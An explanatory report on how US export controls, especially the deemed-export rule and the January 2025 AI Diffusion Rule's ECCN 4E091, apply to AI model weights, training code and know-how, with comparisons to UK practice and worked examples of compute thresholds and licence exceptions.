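# Controlling intangible transfers of AI model weights and technical data

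## What is an intangible transfer, and what is there to transfer in an AI model?

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and information may leave the country and who may receive them. Exporters of sensitive items must apply for an export licence, which permits them to send a specific item to a specific recipient. Governments designed these laws mostly around hardware, which is shipped through customs. But a trained AI model is a file, and much of the skill needed to make one is in people's heads. Export-control officials use the term "intangible transfer" for passing on controlled software or technical information without shipping an object.

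### Licences and control lists

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply mainly to dual-use items, meaning items with civil uses as well as uses in weapons, military operations or terrorism. According to *Part 730*, the general introduction to the EAR, only a relatively small share of exports needs a licence application. Many items are not on any control list, others need a licence only for certain countries, and various exceptions cover more.

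A control list is a catalogue of items that may need a licence. *Part 772*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the American one, the Commerce Control List. It has ten numbered categories, such as electronics (3) and computers (4), each with five lettered groups: equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that starts with its category number and group letter. For example, 3A090, an entry for advanced AI chips, is electronic equipment. The short-lived entry for model weights was 4E091, so BIS classified weights as computer technology, not software.

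An item that is not on the control list may still need a licence because of where it is going, who will use it or what they will use it for, according to the International Trade Administration's *US export licenses navigating issues and resources*. Other countries' controls work in much the same way, partly because they draw on common sources. British dual-use lists, for example, derive from international export-control regimes, according to the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024*.

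Two of the five American groups contain no hardware, for a practical reason. *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts* (Bromley and Maletta, 2018) points out that a complex weapon is less effective if its new owner lacks the software or technical data to run it, and that expert help can be crucial to making some weapons of mass destruction. The paper also looks at past cases of proliferation, in which technical data often did little for the recipient without people to explain it, and data and people together did less without the physical goods.

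Technical data is the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. The US dual-use rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), call it "technology" and include information needed to operate, install, maintain or repair the item. Under the EAR, this information can take any form, including a blueprint, a spoken explanation or what a visitor learns by looking. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practices for Implementing Intangible Transfer of Technology Controls* (2006), agreed by the members of a voluntary export-control regime, covers documents and also assistance, such as training and working knowledge.

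Many entries control only the information that is "required" for the controlled item, rather than nearly everything an engineer knows. BIS gives the example of a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Suppose a manufacturer can reach 399 MHz with methods A, B and C, and can reach 400 MHz by adding D and E. Only D and E are "required" technology, because they are peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance.

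### Three transfers without a shipment

If a manufacturer's employee mails a customer abroad a USB stick holding a controlled drawing of a turbine part, that is an ordinary, tangible export. The University of Cambridge's *Technology and software transfer* puts laptops, tablets and portable drives in the same class. The employee could also send the drawing without any physical object for customs officers to inspect.

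Under the EAR, sending non-public data electronically, such as by email, to someone who will receive it abroad is an export. British practice is similar and depends on the intended recipient's location, according to *Updated UK guidance on export controls*, a summary by the law firm Fieldfisher. Firms whose mail systems automatically forward messages overseas, or divert them for malware checks, therefore need safeguards against exporting by accident.

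The customer can also log in to the manufacturer's server abroad and open the drawing there. Nobody has sent anything in the everyday sense, but the contents now appear on a screen in another country. Fieldfisher gives a stricter example, in which an employee who opens controlled files while travelling needs a licence even without intending to show them to anyone.

In the last case, a foreign engineer visits the factory, and an employee explains how to make the part. Neither the drawing nor the visitor crosses a border at that moment, but US law still treats the briefing as an export, called a "deemed export", because the visitor now has the knowledge.

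The United States makes no legal distinction between tangible and intangible transfers of controlled technology, according to a State Department statement quoted in *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. In practice, the two differ greatly because border officers can inspect a shipment of microelectronics but not an email. Bromley and Maletta add that intangible transfers may leave no clear physical trace, which makes them hard to prevent and hard to prove afterwards, so enforcement relies heavily on companies and universities to police themselves.

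The Wassenaar Arrangement's members also agreed that these controls should not apply to basic scientific research or to information in the public domain. This exemption matters a great deal for AI because researchers publish many of their methods and some companies publish whole models.

### The parts of an AI model

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that put model weights on the American control list, discusses how developers build a model and which part of it is worth controlling.

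The developer begins with the architecture, which is the choice and arrangement of the operations, and writes it into code. The program now runs, but its output is meaningless. The developer then trains the model by feeding in large amounts of data while an optimisation algorithm scores the output and adjusts the model's numerical parameters, the weights, to improve it. In a very simple model, one operation might take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The architecture fixes the form of that sum, and training finds the values of w₁ and w₂. An advanced model has far more weights, but they serve the same purpose of making some results count more than others.

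These parts differ a lot in how hard they are to rebuild:

- **Architecture.** Often easy. Basic designs are frequently public, and an outsider can sometimes work out the rest.
- **Training code.** BIS treats supporting code much like architecture, as something that a rival can find in public or reverse-engineer more easily than it can train new weights. That is probably too quick for the largest developers, whose custom training systems can run to tens of thousands of lines.
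- **Data.** Training takes vast quantities, and volume is only part of the difficulty. Methods of cleaning and selecting data at scale are among the things that developers keep secret.
- **Weights.** For the most advanced models, making them again means training again, on thousands of advanced chips for several months or more.
- **Know-how.** It depends on the piece. A training trick may take two sentences to pass on, while a whole team's experience may take years to acquire.

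BIS concluded that weights can be the most valuable and closely guarded part of a model. Without them, a rival that has the architecture and code has only a program that produces nonsense, and it cannot train its own weights without the chips. Obtaining the weights lets it skip the training and makes it easier to remove the safeguards that developers add to stop a model from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. Anyone can copy, store or send weights without special equipment, so one leak may be enough to spread them worldwide.

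*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. In an interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Anthropic's head of security estimated that he spent almost half of his working time protecting "that one file" containing the weights.

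Model weights differ from the data involved in earlier proliferation, which was of little use without experts to explain it. A thief who can operate a model needs no help from the company that trained it. The thief still needs suitable computers, so physical goods still matter.

It is less obvious than the BIS argument suggests that weights are worth more than know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of the two. Stolen weights give immediate use of one model, while a stolen method gives an advantage in building models, which can carry over from one generation to the next. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes language models more useful by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who had obtained this technique before publication would have had no model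 to run, but could have improved every model they built afterwards.

Methods, however, are valuable only to someone who has the chips, data and engineers to apply them. A terrorist group would clearly gain more from the weights, while a state with its own AI industry might well gain more from the know-how. Know-how is also much harder to guard, because it is spread across code, internal documents, chat messages and people's memories, whereas weights can be kept on a few secured servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most important ideas in the field are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Of the three cases, sending weights is like emailing the drawing, and passing on know-how is like giving the lesson.

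### Compute, access and copying

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. BIS used it as a proxy for a model's capability because research shows that, for a given architecture, more compute generally goes with better performance. It is also convenient because developers budget it in advance. The 2025 rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days.

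Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as methods improve, however. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. If that rate held, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would halve three times in two years, to 1.25 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. BIS expected better measures to emerge and promised to consider them.

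Developers also differ in whether they release their models' weights. The developer of a closed-weight model shares the weights only with those it chooses, though someone could still steal them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run or retrain it without asking the developer.

Most people who use a closed model do so through hosted access. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (API), and the model runs on a server that the developer or a cloud company controls. This resembles the login to a server abroad, except that the user receives answers and never the weights. The 2025 rule put no new restrictions on hosted access, because BIS wanted to limit where weights were stored while letting people around the world keep using the models.

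A developer can copy some of a model's ability without transferring its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation has ordinary uses, such as making a cheaper version of one's own model. It also played a part in the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

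### What a monitor could watch

In 2025, BIS chose two points of control: the chips that developers need in large numbers for training, and the weights that training produces. Anyone enforcing an export control or verifying an agreement between states could monitor AI development at the same two points. Artifact monitoring means checking where finished weights are, who holds them and what they can do. Activity monitoring means checking the training itself through the chips, data centres, records and runs.

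Training a frontier model is a large physical undertaking, so activity monitoring has physical evidence to work with. But inspectors would need intrusive access to data centres and company records, which neither firms nor governments will want to open. Artifact monitoring seems easier in principle because there is a single file to examine. But the file doesn't exist until training has produced it, and an inspector who has found one copy cannot be sure that there are no others.

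Artifact monitoring, the cheaper option, is tempting because access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention. If the weights revealed enough, an inspector might learn from the file what would otherwise take a visit to the data centre. The discussion below works towards the question of whether artifact monitoring can replace activity monitoring.

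## When does sharing technical data with a person count as an export?

When a foreign engineer learns how to make a part on a factory visit, US law treats the lesson as an export to the engineer's home country, even though the engineer took nothing across a border. AI companies face this rule in their own offices because many of their researchers are not American and work with weights and training code every day.

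### The deemed-export rule

Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. The deemed export rule is also in the statute behind the EAR, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers release to a foreign person in the United States, according to the copy of the US Code on CustomsMobile.

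A release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item, by eye or otherwise, and the inspection reveals technology or source code. It also occurs when someone passes technology or source code to a foreign person in speech or writing. Because an inspection counts only if it reveals technology or source code, a visitor who walks past a machine and learns nothing about how it works has received no release, but one who reads the settings off its screen may well have.

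A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a protected individual under immigration law, such as a refugee. Foreign companies and governments are also foreign persons. A Chinese citizen on a work visa is therefore a foreign person. If she gets a green card, she is no longer one, and her employer no longer needs a licence to show her controlled technical data, even though she is still a Chinese citizen.

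The EAR treat the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The State Department's rules for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the ITAR count every country where the person has ever held citizenship and any country of permanent residency, so the same engineer would count as both Iranian and Canadian.

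An employer has to apply for a deemed export licence only if it intends to release controlled technology to a foreign national and would need a licence to send the same technology to that person's home country, according to *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023), an alert from the Commerce Department's inspector general. Whether an employer needs a licence to share a file may therefore depend on which colleague receives it.

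### What falls outside it

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into object code, which computers execute. The deemed-export definition covers source code but expressly excludes object code. A US company can therefore give a foreign employee in Texas a finished program to run, even if emailing that program to the employee's home country would need a licence. This makes some sense, because running a program doesn't usually teach anyone how to write it. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the work is difficult and inefficient, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review essay on whether using an AI model counts as an export.

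Having permission to open a file is also different from opening it. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which rewrote many of these definitions, explains that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology, according to Harvard Law Review. Seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release either. The rule on potential access helps employers whose staff could open thousands of files but never do. But an employer with poor access logs won't know which files its staff opened, or whether it has exported anything.

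Universities rely heavily on the exclusion for fundamental research. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. Technology or software that arises from such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information or briefly delays publication to protect a patent.

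There are two catches. Controlled technology that a company lends to a university project stays controlled, even if the project itself is fundamental research. And once a researcher or company decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR. A university group that means to publish its model can let a foreign doctoral student work on the weights. A company that trains a similar model and keeps the weights secret cannot use this exclusion. (Published information is outside the EAR as well.)

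A separate exclusion covers instruction in catalogue courses and their laboratories. When drafting the 2016 rule, BIS proposed describing this material as general principles commonly taught in schools. Twenty-seven commenters objected that the new wording could bring advanced or novel courses under export control. BIS said it had not intended this and restored the old wording.

The last exclusion is for encrypted data. Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export if it meets all of these conditions:

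- The material is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it, so that it is never in readable form between the sender and the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a US federal standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country in Country Group D:5, a list of arms-embargoed countries that includes China and Russia.

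Data that only passes through a country on the internet does not count as stored there. The sender and recipient can also be the same person, so a laboratory could keep an encrypted backup of its weights on a server in Ireland without exporting them. The exclusion for encrypted data does not cover running the model on that server, because the computer needs the weights in usable form. It also does not apply if the cloud company holds the key.

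Someone who hands over a key, password or other "access information", knowing that this will lead to an unauthorised release, needs the same authorisation as they would to transfer the technology itself. BIS also applies the licence requirement to people who cause a release to themselves, for instance by using a password to open a controlled file.

### Are model weights technology, source code or object code?

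BIS developed these categories for things like blueprints and programs, and weights do not fit any of them very well.

The best argument for treating model weights as technology is that technology includes information needed to use an item, and nobody can use a model without its weights. BIS took this view in 2025 when it put weights in group E of the control list. Harvard Law Review also says that access to weights is probably a release of technology, and quotes law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

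Technology usually means information about an item, such as the drawing of a turbine part, whereas model weights seem closer to the part itself. A person who scrolls through billions of numbers learns almost nothing about how to build a model, so it is odd to say that inspecting them "reveals" technology. However, the definition of a deemed export covers "otherwise transferring" technology as well as releasing it, so giving someone a copy of the weights probably counts as a deemed export, even if no human can read them.

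BIS defines source code as a convenient expression of a process that a programming system can turn into executable form. This definition fits the code for a model's architecture and training, but it fits the weights poorly, because nobody writes them and they are loaded as data rather than compiled into a program.

Weights also fit the definition of object code poorly, though the comparison is more tempting. Both come out of an automated process, are close to unreadable for people and let their holder use a product without learning how to make it. But object code is an executable form that a programming system has compiled from source code, while weights are not compiled and cannot run on their own. BIS also defines a program as a sequence of instructions, and weights are the numbers that the instructions work on.

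A developer might even argue that weights are none of these. Under the EAR, information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the regulations at all. The choice of category has large consequences:

| If weights are… | Giving them to a foreign engineer in the United States | Sending them abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Deemed export | Export |
| Source code | Deemed export | Export |
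| Object code | Not an export | Export |
| None of these | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

If model weights were object code, the government could require a license to send them abroad but would have no deemed-export control over a foreign employee who copied them in California. That would be a strange gap, since insiders are well placed to take them. Classifying weights as "technology" still seems most defensible, mainly because BIS did so. But BIS did it through a special entry, 4E091, and in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule behind that entry and planned to rescind it. The general definitions leave more room for argument.

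Classifying weights as technology also does not by itself create a licence requirement. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list are classified as EAR99. Because 4E091 is no longer enforced, any licence requirement for weights must come from another provision.

### An engineer, a set of weights and a chat window

Suppose a laboratory in California employs an engineer on a work visa, and would need a licence to send its weights and training code to country X. The engineer is a citizen of X and has never been a citizen or permanent resident anywhere else. Weights do not generally require such a licence today, but BIS can impose the requirement on a single company by letter.

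She is a foreign person, and the relevant country is X. The laboratory intends to keep the weights and code secret, so it can't rely on the exclusions for published information or fundamental research. The remaining question is what she receives.

If the laboratory lets the researcher download the weights, it transfers them to her and, assuming that weights are technology, needs a licence first. The answer is less clear if she runs experiments through an internal tool that loads the weights but doesn't let her view or copy them. She gets the model's outputs and has at most potential access to the weights. Under BIS's 2016 interpretation, potential access is not a release. Flying home with the weights on her laptop is an ordinary export, whether the weights are technology or object code.

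The training code is an easier case because it is source code, which the rule covers by name. Reading it on a colleague's screen is enough for a release, even if she does not copy it. If the colleague explains why a training method works, that can also be a release of technology. Still, the laboratory may not need a licence for everything in its code base. Much of a typical code base is open-source libraries, which are published and therefore outside the EAR. Many control-list entries for technology cover only what is "required" for the controlled item. In practice, the laboratory would have to separate its sensitive methods from the rest, which is hard when the same engineers work on both.

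A person with only a chat window types questions and reads answers, but sees no weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology. The Commerce Department nonetheless restricted such access in its June 2026 order to the AI company Anthropic. Rozenshtein has raised a narrower theory, that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology, for example if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. The company would then have released the technology in the answer, and access to the model would only be how the person received it.

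### How BIS enforces the rule

A laboratory that needs a licence for the engineer should expect to wait. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 in the 2023 fiscal year. In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 85% of applications, returned 13% without a decision and denied 2%. These totals cover all exports, from aircraft parts to chemicals, so they reveal little about how applications for foreign employees fare.

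A criminal violation of export controls carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. In 2023, the maximum administrative penalty was $353,534 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in the 2025 fiscal year, but many of the cases involved guns, ammunition and aircraft parts. One defendant received 15 months in prison for offences that involved US Air Force technical data and a foreign national.

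BIS also carried out 1,840 end-use checks that year, 1,786 of them after shipment. These checks can establish whether a machine is where the exporter said it would be, but they are far less useful for finding out what an engineer in California has read. BIS depends largely on employers for that, and its oversight of them has been patchy. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended a programme to monitor whether employers kept to the security conditions in deemed-export licences. In 2011 the GAO found that the Commerce Department still had no such programme, and in 2022 it found that BIS had not fully assessed which universities were most at risk. A BIS official told the inspector general that the agency had since carried out all but one of the recommendations from 2002 and 2022, though the inspector general did not verify this.

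The best-known prosecution for sharing technical data with foreign students is that of John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked on a US Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma actuators, devices that use ionised gas to change the flow of air over a wing. He let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with the project's technical data, and he took project material on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in 2009. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011, ruling that prosecutors had to prove that Roth knew he was acting unlawfully, but not that he knew the data was on the list of military items.

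Roth's case shows that a professor can go to prison partly for what he showed his own students on an American campus. It is weaker evidence about AI laboratories, because prosecutors charged him under the arms-export statute rather than the EAR, the project was plainly military, and the university's export-control officer had warned him. An AI company that gave a foreign employee access to model weights could point to real doubt about whether the law covered the weights, which would make a wilful violation much harder to prove.

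### Is nationality a good test?

A common objection to the deemed-export rule is that citizenship is a poor predictor of whether someone will pass on secrets. Our engineer becomes exempt when her green card arrives, though the card doesn't change how trustworthy she is. The rule also doesn't cover American citizens, even those in debt to a foreign government.

BIS uses a more precise test for some releases abroad. If a foreign company that lawfully holds US technology wants to share it with an employee from a third country, one way to avoid needing a licence is to screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries. These include regular travel there, business relationships, a residence or a salary. BIS states that nationality does not in itself bar access, but it presumes that an employee with such contacts poses a risk of diversion unless it decides otherwise.

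Defenders of the nationality test reply that nationality is easy to check and only decides who needs a licence. Officials can then look at the individual, and the Commerce Department OIG argues that the licence application gives them the information to do so. Screening for contacts is more precise but more intrusive, and the employer must keep the records for at least five years. I think this is a fair defence of nationality as a first filter, but it doesn't address risky people the filter misses.

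The other long-standing complaint is that the rule slows research and drives away talent. BIS accepted a version of this argument in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China but left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement. US companies could therefore release the related technology and software to Chinese nationals in the United States without applying for a licence. BIS and the other agencies involved had concluded that requiring one could damage American innovation and technological leadership.

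The Commerce Department's inspector general objected that this could let the same technology reach China's military. BIS replied that it relied partly on companies to track who had access, since a leak could ruin them and expose them to prosecution. But BIS did not check whether the companies' controls worked. In a later audit, the inspector general reviewed 76 of the 17,801 licences that BIS had approved for exports to China over five years and found none that broke the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. That small sample suggests that BIS handles applications competently, but it is not evidence about releases that don't require a licence.

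Regulators have options between requiring a licence for each employee and imposing no control. For example, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes a rule covering quantum technology that created a general licence for certain deemed exports and required annual reports in return. A similar arrangement for an AI laboratory would avoid the two-month wait and still give BIS some record of who had received what.

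The United Kingdom has no general deemed-export rule. Its controls depend mainly on where the recipient is, so a company in Manchester can usually brief a foreign engineer in its own office without an export licence. The main exception is for information that the company knows, or the government has told it, may contribute to weapons of mass destruction abroad. Instead, the government vets many foreign students and researchers in sensitive subjects once, before they arrive, through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Like a deemed-export rule, the scheme depends on nationality, and it exempts citizens of the United States, EU countries and several other allies.

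## What did the January 2025 US rule on model weights require?

BIS created a new control-list entry for AI model weights, ECCN 4E091, in the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025. It was the first export-control classification for model weights, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a later critical article on the website LessWrong. The rule also put worldwide controls on advanced chips.

No developer ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and until January 2026 to meet the main security conditions for storing weights. BIS called off enforcement before the first deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule's details still matter because any future control on weights would also have to specify how to measure a model and how to treat weights trained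 abroad.

The published notice contains a preamble, in which BIS explained its reasons, and a set of amendments to the regulations. Only the amendments are binding. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy in a database of AI law, reproduces them without the preamble and marks the rule as defunct. The preamble and amendments conflict in several places, sometimes on points that would have decided whether a company needed a licence.

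### Counting to 10²⁶

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined parameters as any values that a model learns during training. These include the weights and the biases, which are constants that the model adds to its sums. The entry did not cover the architecture, the training code or the data.

The operation count included pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and any later training. Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular task or style, therefore counted, but collecting and selecting the data did not.

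BIS showed how to count training operations using a single-layer model that connects I inputs to O outputs and so has N = I × O weights. For each data point, the computer multiplies every weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or 2N. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training therefore takes 6N operations per data point, or 6ND for D data points.

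Engineers use the same formula as a rule of thumb for large language models, with D as the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

Suppose a laboratory in California uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10²⁵ for later training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve harder problems. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so 4E091 covers the finished weights, even though neither stage alone would have reached the threshold. The laboratory could have sent the pre-trained weights abroad before the later training without a licence under this entry.

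BIS anticipated that developers might try to stay under the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data that another model had generated, the developer had to add the operations spent generating those data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training that model too.

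Suppose a rival trains a small model with only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on unpublished answers from the California model. The small model's count is 2 × 10²⁵ plus the California model's 1.1 × 10²⁶, or 1.3 × 10²⁶, before adding the operations used to generate the answers, so it falls under 4E091. If several closed models had supplied the data, the rule counted only the training of the one that had used the most operations, and it counted no operation twice.

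This provision was clever but would have been hard to apply, because a company that buys answers through an API may not know how many operations were used to train the model behind it. The 10% cut-off would also have changed the count abruptly. At 9%, the rival's count would have been 2 × 10²⁵, far below the threshold.

### Published weights and a rising threshold

ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights. This partly restated existing law, since published information is outside the EAR. BIS also argued that open weights let small research groups study safety, small firms build specialised products such as translation apps, and governments examine the risks themselves. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It concluded that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks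 "for now".

People often take an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private. The entry did not control these derived models unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the number needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. In the preamble, BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.

The discrepancy could have affected whether a laboratory applied for a licence. Suppose the 8 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training in the example had produced another developer's open-weight model, and the laboratory had added 2.4 × 10²⁵ of its own, for a total of 1.04 × 10²⁶. Under the binding text, the laboratory could have exported the result freely, but if it had relied on the preamble, it would have applied for a licence. With 3 × 10²⁵ operations of extra training, the model would have exceeded the limit under either figure.

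BIS also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model. Such models would be no better than what anyone could already download, so there is little reason to steal their weights. BIS defined capability as performance on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but did not name the benchmarks.

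Suppose a company published a model that would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The effective threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶, and the California laboratory could export the weights of its model, trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, without a licence. This would be true whoever published the open model, so a Chinese company could in effect have lifted the US control on the laboratory's weights by releasing good enough weights of its own.

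The threshold number of operations could rise, but to give exporters certainty, BIS specified that it should not fall as algorithms improved. Those improvements, however, would let a fixed number of operations produce increasingly capable models.

To claim an exemption, an exporter had to rely on guidance from BIS or on a published technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, not on its own benchmark results. If neither was available, it had to ask BIS for a ruling.

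### Who needed a licence

The rule required a licence to send 4E091 weights from the United States to any destination, from one foreign country to another, or to a new recipient within the same foreign country. BIS pointed out that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries that the earlier controls did not cover. It thought the danger was greater with weights because they are easy to copy.

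BIS treated 18 destinations as partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It chose places whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose companies seemed likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. The list left out many friendly countries, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel.

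BIS would review applications for recipients headquartered outside the United States and these partners under a presumption of denial, though an applicant could still persuade officials to approve. Applications for partner destinations would get a presumption of approval.

The most sensible reading is that BIS would presume denial only for recipients from outside partner countries. In one passage of the preamble, BIS wrote that it would presume denial for "every license application" for these weights, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) repeated this as the policy. In a later passage, however, BIS promised approval for partners. The binding text presumed denial only for recipients from elsewhere and did not mention approval. Presuming denial for everyone would also have made little sense, because BIS let most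 recipients from partner countries have the weights without a license application.

They could do so under License Exception AIA, short for Artificial Intelligence Authorization. A licence exception lets an exporter go ahead without applying, provided that it meets the stated conditions. For weights, these were:

- The recipient, and any ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in the United States or a partner destination.
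- The recipient was not located in Macau or in an arms-embargoed (D:5) country.
- The weights would sit in a facility that met BIS's security conditions.

The recipient's headquarters therefore mattered more than where it received the weights. A French company could receive weights in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not, even at an office in France.

A worldwide licence requirement for technology would normally also cover deemed exports, which are releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Laboratories would therefore have needed licences for many of their own staff. BIS created an exemption to avoid this. In the preamble, it described the exemption as covering "persons employed by" companies headquartered in the United States or a partner destination, but the binding text covered only "permanent regular employees". Elsewhere in the EAR, that term means people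 employed for at least a year and some long-term contractors who work full-time for the company.

The engineer on a work visa from the earlier example could therefore have worked with her laboratory's weights without a licence, whatever country she came from. A summer intern or visiting professor from the same country would probably have needed one, because the ordinary deemed-export rule still applied to them. BIS had dropped most of the nationality test for weights at the firms where it would have applied most often.

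The United States claims authority over some goods made abroad with the help of US technology or equipment, under what BIS calls foreign direct product rules. BIS wrote a new one for model weights. It applied to weights that met the definition in 4E091 and were produced outside the United States with equipment that included advanced chips or computers subject to the EAR.

The rule used wording written for factories. It referred to the product of "a complete plant or 'major component' of a plant", and BIS explained that chips and servers counted as major components. For example, a French developer might train a model in Paris with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, using chips from Taiwan. Those chips would already be subject to the EAR because their makers used American technology, so the weights would be too, even if no American had worked on them. The developer could send the weights to a Swedish company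 under the licence exception, but would need a US licence to send them to a Brazilian one.

BIS specified that weights remained controlled after fine-tuning or quantisation, which stores the same weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This applied even if the developer did the extra work on uncontrolled chips. The California laboratory would also have gained little by sending its unfinished model abroad and completing the training there on US-controlled chips, because the same rule would have covered the finished weights.

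### Duties on cloud companies and data centres

A foreign company can set up an American subsidiary, rent chips from an American cloud provider and train its model in Texas. The weights are still in the country when the provider hands them over, but the subsidiary could email them to its parent the next day. The only barrier is a legal duty that the subsidiary may not know about or may ignore.

BIS added red flag 28 to its list of warning signs for exporters. It applied to anyone providing computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a company headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, outside the United States and the partner destinations. The provider was expected to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for any required licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that if the weights went abroad without a licence, the provider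 would have aided and abetted the violation.

The red flag depended heavily on the customer's honesty. A customer planning to break the law would be unlikely to admit it when asked, although a record of the question would make it harder to claim ignorance later.

The rule set stricter duties for "validated end users", the data-centre operators that BIS approved in advance to receive large numbers of advanced chips abroad. Paragraph 7 of their guidelines barred them from training a 4E091 model, even in part, outside the United States and the partner destinations. They also could not rent out computers for such training to companies from anywhere else. But they could fine-tune a finished 4E091 model using no more than 25% of the operations in its original training. For the California model, trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be 2.75 × 10²⁵.

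This limit let customers abroad have a model adapted to their language or industry without moving the main training there. It restricted what a data centre could do with a closed model. A separate 25% limit determined whether a model derived from open weights needed a licence.

Under paragraph 8, a validated operator could store 4E091 weights in a partner country. It could also store them elsewhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries if the facility's owner or operator was from the United States or a partner country and met the conditions in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. License Exception AIA applied the conditions in those three paragraphs too, including to facilities that BIS had not validated.

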